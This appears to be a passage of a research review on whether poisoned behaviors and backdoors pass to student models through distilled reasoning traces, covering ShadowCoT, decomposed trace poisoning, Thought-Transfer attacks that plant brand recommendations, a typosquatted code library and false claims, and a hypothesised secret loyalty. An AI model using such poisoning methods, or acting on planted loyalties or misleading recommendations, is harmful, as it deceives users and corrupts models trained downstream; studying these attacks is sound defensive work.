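# Whether Poisoned Behaviors Pass to Student Models Through Distilled Reasoning Traces

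## What is reasoning distillation, and where can poison enter it?

Reasoning distillation trains a language model, the student, on worked solutions written by a stronger model, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. If training goes well, it learns to write long step-by-step solutions and gains much of the teacher's skill at mathematics, programming and science questions. But the solutions may also carry things the trainers did not want, such as a hidden reaction to a particular input, a bad habit of reasoning, or a general tendency of the teacher.

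A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Such a model first writes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text in which it tries an approach, checks a result or corrects a mistake. It then writes the final answer, which is meant for the user.

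Traces can be very long. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 writes its trace between a pair of tags so that software can easily separate it from the answer. It uses fewer than 100 reasoning tokens on a question like 1 + 1, but it averaged 8,793 on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions and used more than 18,000 on the hardest of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that writes no separate trace, averaged 711 tokens on the same problems.

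### From the teacher's text to the student

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, set out the usual procedure. The trainer starts from a set of questions with known answers, and the teacher writes a trace and a final answer for each. The trainer then compares the teacher's final answers with the known ones and throws away every example in which the two differ. Last comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer adjusts the student's parameters so that the student becomes more likely to reproduce the remaining traces and answers. The quantity that this training pushes down, the loss, is

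$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,\hat r,\hat y)} \log P_S(\hat r,\hat y \mid x) = -\sum_{(x,\hat r,\hat y)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_S(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Here $x$ is a question, $\hat r$ the teacher's trace, $\hat y$ the teacher's final answer and $P_S$ the probability that the student assigns. The right-hand side writes the same quantity token by token, where $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the tokens of the trace followed by those of the final answer. The question serves only as context, so the loss does not penalize the student for failing to predict it.

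Every token of the trace and answer counts equally in this sum, so with a 5,000-token trace and a 300-token answer, the trace supplies 5,000 of the 5,300 terms. The correctness check covers only the final answer. An odd step in a trace that reaches the correct answer therefore passes the check, and its tokens go into training with the same weight as any others.

Training on text sampled from the teacher, without the probabilities behind the text, is sequence distillation. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 35%, and the draw happens to fall on "therefore". The student's target at that position is then "therefore" and nothing else. In logit distillation the target is the teacher's whole list of probabilities: the 60%, the 35% and the tiny values for all the other tokens. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation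 for Large Language Models*, write the loss at one position as

$$\ell = -\sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $c$ the question and the text so far, $q$ the teacher's probability for a token and $\pi$ the student's. If $q$ puts all its weight on one token, this reduces to a single term of the first formula.

Logit distillation gives the student more information per token, but it requires the teacher's probabilities, which the owners of proprietary models often withhold. It also requires the two models to share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and models from different families usually don't. Kajitsuka and colleagues say that reasoning distillation mostly uses text alone because of these two obstacles. Some owners also hide the reasoning traces, which leaves the trainer with only the final answers or a reconstruction of the traces.

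In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions itself and the teacher only supplies its probabilities along the way. This leaves no stored teacher traces to tamper with, but a compromised teacher still sets the student's target at every token.

### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

The best-known case of reasoning distillation is DeepSeek's. Together with R1, the company released six student models, which it built from existing models in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. It trained all six on the same 804,745 examples, about half of them mathematics and a quarter code. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, so the corpus contains about 4.3 billion tokens, too many for any team to read.

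For the reasoning part, about 600,000 examples, the developers sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. They checked correctness with fixed rules where the task allowed it, and otherwise had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model from the same company, compare the response with a reference answer. They also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because these were hard to read. The remaining 200,000 or so examples include writing, translation and factual questions, and some came from DeepSeek-V3's training data.

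The common description of these students as "distilled from R1" may be slightly inaccurate. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the 800,000 samples as R1's output in its section on the students, but its data appendix traces the reasoning examples to a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from after the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards a model for good outputs. By the appendix's account, the reasoning traces came from an earlier version of R1. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, but it would matter to somebody tracing an inherited behavior back to its source.

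DeepSeek trained each student on the corpus for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives DeepSeek's own figures for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students.

| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024, problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
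| Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| Llama, 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% |

R1 solved 79.8% and GPT-4o 9.3%. DeepSeek's team also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher, and it reached only 47.0%. This is a strong argument for distillation for anyone who cannot afford a frontier-sized training run. However, when Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with recent Qwen2.5 students, most of them got worse at mathematics after distillation. Distillation helped in most cases on a set of reasoning tasks that the researchers had picked because the students still had much to learn there.

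By 2026 the practice is routine. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) describe distillation from stronger to weaker models as especially prominent in current training and as a common way to pass on reasoning. Song and Zheng see use of the on-policy variant growing. These are specialists' judgments, not counts. The corpora range from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples to small curated sets such as s1K, which has about a thousand.

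### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned traces

A backdoor is a behavior that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Backdoors are hard to notice because the model typically performs as well as before on ordinary inputs, according to *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of backdoor attacks that exploit reasoning. The trigger may be a visible word or sentence, or something less conspicuous, such as a writing style or a type of sentence structure. A poisoned trace is a reasoning trace that someone has altered so that a model trained on it learns a behavior the trainer did not intend.

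Suppose a company trains a student model on 10,000 traces for arithmetic word problems. Someone has altered 100 of them, all about ferries, by adding the step "Ferry fares always round up to the next whole euro." After training, the student gets train and bus fares right, but when a ferry ticket costs 7.50 euros, it answers 8. The mention of a ferry is the trigger, and rounding up is the planted behavior. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned, is 1%.

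To measure how well the backdoor took hold, a tester asks the model 200 new questions about ferries, and it rounds up in 150 of them. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the planted behavior appears, here 75%. To interpret that rate, the tester should put the same questions to a student trained on the unaltered traces, because that student may also sometimes round up by mistake. The test should also include questions about trains and buses, because a model that rounds up everywhere has learned a general error rather than a backdoor in the strict sense.

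Now suppose that the fares in the 100 altered examples all come to whole euros. Rounding up changes nothing, so the final answers are correct and the examples pass the trainer's check. This is clean-label poisoning, in which the question and the final answer stay correct and only other text is altered. It is a natural worry for reasoning distillation because so much text lies between the question and the answer.

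Many of the attacks that Hu and colleagues collect involve no training. The attacker puts misleading worked examples in a trained model's prompt, and the effect is limited to that prompt. Others alter the reasoning steps in fine-tuning data, such as data for models that write code or agents that carry out multi-step tasks. These are the attacks relevant to distillation, because a distillation corpus is fine-tuning data generated by another model.

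### Three routes

Poison can enter when someone edits the traces after the teacher generates them. It can also come from the teacher itself, which may have a backdoor or an unwanted general tendency, even if nobody edits the traces. The student trains on quite different text in each case.

If someone edits the corpus, the teacher may still be sound. The editor could be a contributor to a public dataset, a company that resells traces, or the teacher's owner, who may want to hinder copying. The student trains on the altered text, often mixed with many more ordinary examples. If the planted behavior depends on a trigger, the trigger will normally be in the training text too, like the ferries above. An inspector could therefore find the poison in principle, but there is a lot of text to check, and the altered steps may look like ordinary reasoning. Anyone who still has the teacher's original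 output could find the poison by comparing the two versions.

A teacher with a hidden trigger leaves much less evidence in the corpus. The backdoor was planted during the teacher's own training, and the student's trainer, unaware of it, collects the teacher's solutions to ordinary questions. If the ferry model from the example becomes a teacher and its new owner asks it only about trains and buses, the student reads correct solutions that contain neither a ferry nor a rounded fare. For the backdoor to pass on, it would have to leave some mark on the teacher's ordinary writing, perhaps a slight preference for one wording over another. In logit distillation, it could also affect the probabilities of tokens the teacher never wrote, which gives the student more to learn from. If the trainer's questions include ferries, the planted behavior appears in the corpus, and the student is in much the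 same position as one trained on an edited corpus.

The remaining possibility is a teacher with an unwanted disposition, a general tendency that needs no trigger, such as readiness to accept harm to others. The tendency is present while the teacher writes every trace, including traces about geometry or train fares. It can arise without anyone planting it, and the teacher's own developers may be unaware of it. The student again reads correct solutions to ordinary questions. Some of them may show the tendency in a remark or in the way the teacher weighs two options, but a geometry proof may contain nothing that a human reader could point to. Checking final answers would not catch such examples, and neither would searching for triggers. Measuring the attack success rate also requires a different kind of test, because no special input sets the behavior off. Experimenters have to question the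 student on subjects where the tendency would show, such as whether some harm is acceptable, and compare its replies with those of a student whose teacher lacked the tendency.

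## Does poisoned reasoning change a student's answers, or only its reasoning?

An attacker can poison a distillation corpus by altering whole examples, adding a trigger to the question and making both the reasoning trace and the final answer wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the trace. In experiments, altering whole examples changed most of the student's answers, while altering only the trace changed most of the student's traces but only a minority of its answers. The reasons for this difference matter to any trainer who relies on checking answers.

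### Poison in every part of the example

*ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) poisoned the question, reasoning and answer together. Each malicious example has a question with a trigger phrase added, fluent reasoning that contains a mistake, and the wrong answer that results. The researchers tested four small open models, including the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled students, on arithmetic, algebra, formal logic and common-sense questions. The highest attack success rate was 94.4%, for Mistral-7B on algebra. The average was 91.2% across the four model-task pairs used to compare ShadowCoT with earlier attacks. On questions without the trigger, the compromised Mistral-7B was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 89.1% for an unaltered copy.

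These rates count every wrong answer to a prompt with the trigger as a success. The unaltered model also gets about 11% of the questions wrong, so a few of these successes are probably ordinary mistakes.

ShadowCoT also involves much more than an edited dataset. The attacker finds the attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) that matter most for a task and retrains them in several stages, which include a round of reinforcement learning and selecting the best corrupted reasoning chains by hand. The attack also shifts the model's internal values and output probabilities while it is answering. Without this last step, the success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 91.3% to 78.4%, so the retraining accounted for most of the attack's success. Someone who can only upload a dataset would not control that retraining.

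These attacks work because, in each example, the trigger predicts the mistaken step and the mistaken step predicts the wrong answer, so training strengthens both connections. Training can also connect the trigger directly to the wrong answer. On some prompts, Zhao and colleagues' models gave a wrong answer even though none of the preceding steps was wrong. The researchers call this shortcutting and saw it mostly on the easier arithmetic questions.

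The wrong answers also make these attacks easier to detect. The trainer's usual check of final answers removes a ShadowCoT-style example before the student sees it. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) note in *Thought-Transfer* that a trainer can also detect the earlier attacks with high success rates comparatively easily by comparing answers with the truth. The check requires a known answer, which mathematics problems have but requests for advice or an essay lack, so it protects a general-purpose corpus less.

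Some attacks, such as BadChain, work only through the prompt. Zhao and colleagues note that BadChain changes neither the weights nor the training data. It therefore leaves nothing in the model for a student to inherit.

### Poison in the trace alone

To get past the answer check, an attacker has to keep the answers correct. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tested whether such an attack still works. They followed s1, the published training recipe behind the small s1K dataset. Its traces come from Google's Gemini, so this is a small case of reasoning distillation. The researchers mixed poisoned examples into the 1,000 clean ones and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones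 fixed.

The poisoned examples use four similar problems, each of which is to find the last three digits of a product. The product is either $x!$, which multiplies all whole numbers from 1 to $x$, or the product of the first $x$ numbers in the Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne sequence. A poisoned example might pose the factorial problem. Its trace starts on that problem, then switches to solving the Fibonacci one, with the claim that the two are equivalent. The final answer is still correct for the factorial problem.

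Other examples lead from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers in the same way, and others from Lucas to Mersenne numbers. No single example contains the whole route. Foerster and colleagues call this decomposed poison, and the attacker hopes the student will join the pieces and move from factorials to Mersenne numbers. They use the problem itself as the trigger, however the user words it, instead of adding a trigger word.

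After training, Foerster and colleagues asked the student 400 questions, 100 for each problem, using values of $x$ that were not in the training data. They counted a trace as poisoned only if it ended on a different problem from the one in the question, so a detour that the student later abandoned did not count. An answer counted as poisoned if it was recognizably about a different problem. The table gives their results for seven corpora with increasing amounts of poison.

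| Poisoned samples per problem | Traces that end on another problem | Answers about another problem | Answers with the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 73.00% |
| 20 | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67.00% |
| 30 | 23.75% | 5.50% | 67.25% |
| 40 | 30.75% | 4.50% | 66.00% |
| 50 | 58.00% | 11.75% | 67.50% |
| 60 | 57.50% | 13.00% | 66.75% |
| 70 | 63.75% | 14.00% | 68.00% |

With 10 samples per problem, the poison had no effect. With 70, nearly two thirds of the traces ended on the wrong problem, compared with 14% of the answers. The trace figure is a little low because it includes questions about the Mersenne problem, which comes last in the chain, so their traces can only move to an earlier problem. Without those questions, Foerster and colleagues report 85%. The students rarely followed the whole chain, and no more than 3% of factorial questions ended on Mersenne numbers in any of these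 runs.

The poisoning rate was high. The study's text and appendix count 210 poisoned samples in the biggest corpus, or 17.4% of it. The main table instead lists 70 samples for each of four problems, or 280 in total, which would be more than a fifth of the corpus. The lower count is consistent with 70 samples per link, since joining four problems takes only three links. The 280 may be the number of training values that the researchers tested afterwards. The effect was already gone at a poisoning rate of about 3%.

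The researchers repeated the experiment with two sets of programming problems, one about overlapping time intervals and one about sequences of numbers. At the highest poisoning rate, 41.25% of the traces and 9.25% of the answers followed the poison on the interval problems, compared with 35.75% and 8.25% on the sequence problems. They suspect that these rates are lower than in the original experiment because the sentences linking these problems were longer and clumsier.

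A buyer who tested such a student on the usual benchmarks might not notice the poisoning. The poisoned students did about as well as a clean one on MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the clean student solved 13 and the nine poisoned students solved between 7 and 11 each. These AIME results can't settle much, because the test is small and there was only one clean run. The student with the least poison also did worse than the clean one, although none of its traces drifted.

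### Did the students correct themselves?

Foerster and colleagues explain the gap between traces and answers by saying that reasoning models can often recover from a planted detour by reasoning further, and that a model's final answer depends less on its trace than the trace suggests. They conclude that reasoning gives these models "an emergent form of backdoor robustness".

There is little evidence that students openly correct themselves. The most heavily poisoned student openly argued about the false connection in 17 of 680 traces (2.5%). In one, it debated whether the user had asked about a factorial or Fibonacci numbers, considered that the question might be a bad translation, and settled on the wrong problem. Sometimes a student mentioned the false connection without following it, or returned to the original problem without comment, but the researchers do not report how often.

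A trace does not count as poisoned if the student returned to the right problem within it. Such corrections can explain why no more than 63.75% of traces drifted, but not why most of the drifted traces came before an answer about the right problem. Even if every poisoned answer followed a poisoned trace, only 14 in about 64 drifted traces, or 22%, carried over to the answer. Adding more poison made more traces drift but did not raise this share, which was 32% with 20 samples per problem and between 15% and 23% with more. In the remaining cases, the student must have returned to the right problem after the trace ended.

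Models can correct an error that late. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of four models, including three of DeepSeek's distilled students, and let them continue. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the DeepSeek students kept the mistake in their traces to the end but still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. On harder problems, silent corrections occurred in 41% to 59% of cases.

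Phan and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations for the recoveries. The models recovered on newly written questions too, so they had not just memorized the answers to a public benchmark. They recovered even when the researchers hid the question during the answer, so they were not just solving the problem again. The researchers found a direction in the models' internal activity associated with recovery. Pushing a model's activity along this direction made the model better at finding errors, and pushing the opposite way made it worse.

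However, the models rarely corrected their own mistakes. In untouched traces, a model reached a wrong conclusion and then gave the correct answer in at most 1.9% of cases. Because wrong conclusions were rare, a fairer measure is the share of them that the models corrected in the answer, which was about 11% at most by the figures of Phan and colleagues. Planted errors often fall in problems that the model can otherwise solve, while its own mistakes are probably concentrated in problems that are too hard for it. If so, silent correction protects the answer only where the model could have solved the problem without the trace.

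The factorial question is easy because the answer is always 000 from $x = 15$ upwards, and a capable model can show this in a few lines. In the examples Foerster and colleagues print, the student works out the original problem again from the beginning in its final answer. A poison aimed at problems the student can solve only with a long trace might have quite different effects.

Other experiments with planted errors are less reassuring. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes tests of four kinds of bad reasoning, one of which replaces the question with a slightly different one, much like the step from factorials to Fibonacci numbers. The models could identify most of the bad reasoning when it appeared outside their own traces. When the same text was inserted into their traces, they struggled to recover and their scores fell significantly.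 Larger models sometimes recovered less well than smaller ones. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes tests on models of 7 to 671 billion parameters. All of them corrected some planted errors, but every model except DeepSeek's R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

In these experiments, the researchers showed a model an error it had never learned to make. A poisoned student has learned to take the detour during training, so it might be less likely to detect the problem.

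### Does the answer depend on the trace?

The other explanation, the loose link between trace and answer, fits the data better. But the link may be loose because the poisoned examples taught the student to make it so. For one poisoned example with question $x$, altered trace $r^*$ and correct answer $\hat y$, the loss in supervised fine-tuning splits into two parts:

$$-\log P_S(r^*,\hat y \mid x) \;=\; -\log P_S(r^* \mid x)\;-\;\log P_S(\hat y \mid x, r^*).$$

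Training on a poisoned example lowers both parts of the loss. Lowering the part with $P_S(r^* \mid x)$ makes the student more likely to write a trace that starts on factorials and ends on Fibonacci numbers. Lowering the part with $P_S(\hat y \mid x, r^*)$ makes it more likely to give the correct factorial answer after such a trace. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that their training should in principle teach the model to ignore the poisoned parts of the trace.

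In one variation, they replaced the correct answers with poisoned ones in the examples that lead from Lucas to Mersenne numbers, and left the answers to the other examples correct. On new questions about Lucas numbers, 84% of the student's answers then followed the poison. The same student's rate stayed at about 14% on the questions whose training answers had been left correct. This looks more like a student reproducing the traces and answers it was shown than a general resistance that comes with reasoning. ShadowCoT fits this reading too, since its examples contain wrong answers and its models give wrong answers.

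Foerster and colleagues hypothesize that the special tokens separating the trace from the answer work as switches, so that the student ties poisoned reasoning to the token that opens the trace and ordinary reasoning to the token that opens the answer. They had already placed their own marker before each planted detour. When they also put it at the start of the poisoned examples' answers, the share of poisoned answers rose from 14% to 19.25% at the highest poisoning rate, and from 4.5% to 8.25% with 40 samples per problem. They also saw traces with stray markers in which the student changed problems at each marker. These results are suggestive, but even with the extra marker, more than 80% of answers were free of the poison.

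The figure of 14% may be too low. Foerster and colleagues noticed answers that returned to the original problem but used the number from the diverted trace. They don't count such an answer as poisoned, because it doesn't mention another problem. The share of correct values isn't a reliable measure either. The last three digits of $x!$ are 000 from $x = 15$ on, because 5, 10 and 15 each contribute a factor of five and there are plenty of factors of two. The product of the first $x$ Fibonacci numbers also ends in 000 from $x = 15$ on, because the fifth, tenth and fifteenth Fibonacci numbers are all multiples of five. A student that solves the Fibonacci problem instead of the factorial one will therefore usually report the right number by accident. The researchers note that this overlap makes the poison harder to notice.

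The link between trace and answer is also loose in models that nobody has poisoned. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines a model trained on clean, artificially generated school mathematics problems. Among the model's correct answers, 0.5% came with an invalid trace on the shortest problems tested and 31.6% on the longest. Foerster and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) that put misleading hints in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hint out of its trace 59% of the time and R1 81% of the time, even when the hint had influenced them. A model's answer can evidently depend on things its trace leaves out.

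However, an answer may still depend on a trace that contains an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but reached a correct final answer. Only two had a substantive failure in the argument for that answer, and in both the faulty reasoning happened to lead to the correct answer. In the other 22, the error did not undermine the argument, for example because the model repaired it later or made it while exploring an approach. The sample is small, but it suggests that we should not assume every flawed trace had no effect on the answer. If answers did not depend on traces at all, distilled traces would probably not improve students as much as they do.

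### How far the protection extends

The student models of Foerster and colleagues were protected under fairly special conditions. They could solve the original problems without the planted detour, and their poisoned training examples always paired a trace about one problem with a correct answer to another. An attack may do much better when neither condition holds. Some attackers do not need to change the answer, such as those who want the student to waste computation on long traces.

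Later work does not support the view that students are generally robust. Chaudhari and colleagues, including several members of Foerster's team, describe the earlier success rates of 5% to 15% as limited and report rates above 70% on the tasks they targeted, again with clean questions and correct answers in the training data. They altered the traces without breaking the reasoning that leads to the correct answer. This probably worked better because such examples do not train the student to disregard its own trace.

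## Can poisoned traces on one subject change answers on another?

In an experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues, ten altered traces about organic chemistry changed a student's advice about online privacy. The student recommended one brand of VPN (a virtual private network, which encrypts internet traffic) in 69% of its replies to privacy questions. None of its 1,000 training questions was about privacy, and every altered example kept its original question and correct answer. By contrast, Foerster and colleagues used more than 200 altered traces and changed only 14% of their student's answers.

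The results of Chaudhari and colleagues' Thought-Transfer attack should worry anyone who trains on public reasoning data. However, readers can easily misread two of their claims, that the target subject is unseen in training and that the poisoned dataset improves a student's test scores.

### An altered copy of a public dataset

In this scenario, the attacker alters a few traces in a reasoning dataset and publishes the result where other people look for training data, so the poison comes from the editing and not from the teacher. Chaudhari and colleagues list about 76,000 downloads a month for one such dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, which covers several subjects, and about 2,000 for another, s1K.

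If the dataset has $m$ examples and the attacker alters the first $p$ of them, the student trains on

$$D = \{(x_i, r_i^*, \hat y_i)\}_{i=1}^{p}\;\cup\;\{(x_j, \hat r_j, \hat y_j)\}_{j=p+1}^{m},$$

where $x$ is a question, $\hat r$ an original trace, $r^*$ an altered trace and $\hat y$ the correct final answer. In most of the experiments $m$ is 1,000 and $p$ is 10. This is clean-label poisoning, so a trainer who compares the final answers with known ones will not remove any of the ten examples.

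Chaudhari and colleagues assume that the attacker expects users to fine-tune a model on the traces but has no control over the training. The attacker doesn't know which model users will choose, how long they will train it, or whether they will train it further afterwards, and can't interfere with the student once it is in use. ShadowCoT requires far more access to the model. However, a Thought-Transfer attacker has to persuade people to download the altered copy of s1K. The clean version is free, so the copy would have to look new or better.

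The attacker picks a target subject that none of the training questions covers. To measure success, the researchers ask the student new questions on that subject and check each reply against a yes-or-no rule, such as whether it recommends a particular brand. The attacker also wants the student to do well on standard tests, because people are more likely to adopt a model with good scores.

### Two ways of blending

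The poison is reasoning about the target subject that contains the recommendation or the false claim. Chaudhari and colleagues had a reasoning model write it, then compared two ways of inserting it into the traces of ordinary training examples, which they call carriers.

The simpler way to combine the traces is to add the foreign reasoning after the original trace, joined by a short linking phrase. A chemistry trace altered this way solves its problem and then turns abruptly to, say, the privacy settings of a health insurance app. This makes the trace much longer, and a reader who gets that far will notice the break. The other way is to have a language model merge the two traces into one. In one published example, the merged trace compares the careful choice of chemicals for a reaction with the protection of research data online, and then returns to the chemistry. The merged trace can be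 of normal length and still leads to the original answer. However, this method needs an extra model call for each altered trace, and the results vary from call to call.

Joined and merged traces were about equally good at planting a book recommendation, with success rates of 78.7% and 79.0%. Merged traces were better at planting a false chemistry concept (43.0% compared with 34.3%), perhaps because the false idea is used in solving the problem rather than added after the problem is solved. The researchers used merged traces in all their other experiments, partly because they were harder for an automated checker to detect. They don't report how well joined traces would carry poison from one subject to another.

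### Results by goal

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it for three passes over the data, then asked it 100 questions on the target subject that had not appeared in training. The table gives the results for merged traces.

| Planted behavior | Subject of the altered examples | Altered traces | Attack success rate |
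|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a fictional chemistry textbook | Organic chemistry | 10 of 1,000 | 79% |
| Claiming that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic | Organic chemistry | 10 of 1,000 | 43% |
| Recommending a particular VPN brand | Organic chemistry | 10 of 1,000 | 69% |
| Claiming that a VPN gives complete anonymity | Organic chemistry | 10 of 1,000 | 22% |
| Loading the wrong library in web-scraping code | Mixed programming tasks | 200 of 20,000 | 98% |

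Before training, the model showed none of the first four behaviors. Chaudhari and colleagues summarize their results as success rates above 70%, but only the textbook and code goals exceed that figure. The rates for the two chemistry goals are averages over three training runs, which differed by about two percentage points, while the researchers give single figures for the other goals.

The code goal has the most direct security consequences. Python programmers commonly use a library called BeautifulSoup for web scraping, which means collecting data from websites automatically. The poisoned student instead loaded an unverified library whose name differs from the real one by a single character. If an attacker published a malicious package under that name, anyone who installed it to run the student's code would also run the attacker's code.

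To check whether the poison affected only the target subject, the researchers also asked 100 questions on other topics, such as physics and mathematics. For the two chemistry goals, the planted behavior never appeared in the replies. This is good evidence that the student did not mention the book everywhere, but weaker evidence that the behavior was limited to the target subject, because the researchers describe the other questions only by subject and don't say whether any asked for reading advice. A request for a physics textbook would be a harder test than a physics problem. The researchers report no such check for the VPN and code goals, so the VPN student may also have recommended the brand in replies about travel or home computers, for example.

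All these figures come from one team, and no other team appears to have published a replication or reply by early October 2026. Chaudhari and colleagues used only Qwen2.5 models, so it is unclear how well the attack works on other models.

### Why recommendations are easier to plant than false facts

Recommendations succeeded much more often than false claims, at 79% compared with 43% in chemistry and 69% compared with 22% for VPNs. Chaudhari and colleagues think that false claims have to compete with correct information from pretraining, the model's initial training on a large body of general text. Foerster and colleagues suggest something similar about mathematical and scientific knowledge. Recommendations have much less to compete with, because a reply can name a brand and still give sound privacy advice, and the model learned nothing in pretraining that contradicts a recommendation for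 a made-up textbook.

The scoring also makes it easier for a recommendation to count as a success than for a false claim to. A reply with ten sensible tips and one mention of the brand counts as a full success. A false claim counts only if it appears in the student's explanation, where it may conflict with other things the student says.

The chemistry examples show that a reply can express the planted concept and still reach the right conclusion. Aromaticity is a special stability that some ring-shaped molecules get from the way their electrons spread around the ring. Benzene is the best-known aromatic molecule, but there are many others, including the cyclopentadienyl anion, a ring of five carbon atoms with a negative charge. The poisoned student wrongly said that this anion was not aromatic because it was not like benzene. It gave the same false reason for saying that cyclooctatetraene,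 a ring of eight carbon atoms, was not aromatic, but that conclusion is correct. The researchers present both replies as examples of the planted concept, so the 43% may include replies with correct conclusions. If so, fewer than 43% of the student's conclusions were wrong.

Both kinds of poison were less successful when the target was privacy than when it was chemistry, by ten percentage points for recommendations and about twice that for false claims. The researchers attribute the drop to the distance between the carrier subject and the target. But they also replaced a fictional book with a real VPN brand, and a claim about molecules with a claim about anonymity, and the VPN claim may be harder to plant. Measuring the effect of distance would require planting the same behavior through chemistry traces and through privacy traces, then comparing the results.

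The code result does not fit the explanation based on prior knowledge. The model surely saw the correct library name many times in pretraining, yet it used the wrong one in 98% of its replies. In one printed trace, the student recalls the correct name and then rejects it, falsely claiming that the other is the latest version. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the high rate to a distinctive pattern that is easy to learn, the predictable syntax of code, and the wide mix of programming tasks among the carriers.

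The number of altered traces probably mattered too. The poisoning rate was 1% in all five experiments, but that meant 200 altered traces for the code goal and only 10 for each of the others. Students trained on 200 false chemistry traces might also have given false answers much more often, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the difference comes from the type of knowledge or the number of altered traces.

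### Why ten traces were enough

Foerster and colleagues also changed only the traces, yet most of their student's answers were not poisoned. The two studies' results most likely differ because the students learned different things from their training examples about how a trace relates to its answer.

Foerster and colleagues tested their student on the same kind of question they had used in training, so the student had practiced giving the right answer after a trace about the wrong problem.

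In Thought-Transfer, the altered examples ask about chemistry, and they train the student to leave the VPN out of chemistry answers, where it would make no sense. None of the training examples ask about privacy, so none teach the student to recommend the VPN in a privacy trace and then omit it from the answer. When a user asks about privacy, the student mentions the VPN in its trace and then gives an answer consistent with that trace, as most of its other training examples have taught it to do.

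The questions also differed. The factorial problem has one correct answer, and a capable model can still work it out after a detour. A question about how to protect one's browsing history has many acceptable answers, some of which reasonably include a VPN, so the student has no mistake to correct. Foerster and colleagues also counted an answer as poisoned only if it was about a different problem, which is a much larger change than adding a brand name.

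Neither team tested these explanations. The studies also used different models, and Foerster and colleagues used LoRA. A direct test would use Thought-Transfer to plant a wrong method for a type of mathematics problem that the student can already solve. The false chemistry concept is the closest existing case. Its success rate of 43% lies between the 14% in Foerster and colleagues' study and the 79% for the textbook.

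The forum post *reasoning traces as a path to data efficient generalization* makes a more general argument that a few poisoned traces could have wide effects. Its example is a model with a secret loyalty to a person or organization. If an attacker trains the model only on questions and answers, the model learns what to say in particular situations, so the attacker needs examples of many different situations. A trace also shows how to get from the situation to the answer, and the model might apply the same reasoning in new situations. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result, and the post does not discuss Thought-Transfer. It leaves open whether a model would learn a strategy or only the surface form of the reasoning. One of its proposed tests is whether the model holds back when acting would not serve the goal.

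Thought-Transfer's printed replies give mixed evidence on whether the student adapts its VPN recommendation to the user's situation or inserts the brand whenever security comes up. When a user asked about an employer who monitors network traffic, the student recommended the VPN for personal devices, and for the work laptop only if the employer allows it, which is a reasonable adaptation. When a therapist asked about confidential online sessions, the student offered the VPN as an example of end-to-end encryption, which a VPN does not provide. That looks more like habit. Two replies are too few to settle the question, and Thought-Transfer includes no test in which the recommendation would clearly be bad for the user.

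The reasoning text can be essential to planting a behavior. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a triggered behavior in coding agents and found that the attack almost entirely failed when they left out the reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. However, their attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process.

### Longer thinking and larger models

If reasoning helps models recover from poison, students that think for longer should show less poisoned behavior. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by varying the thinking budget, the number of tokens the student may spend on its trace. Test scores rose with the budget, but the success rate for planting a recommendation stayed at about 80%, as expected if the recommendation contains no error that more thinking could reveal.

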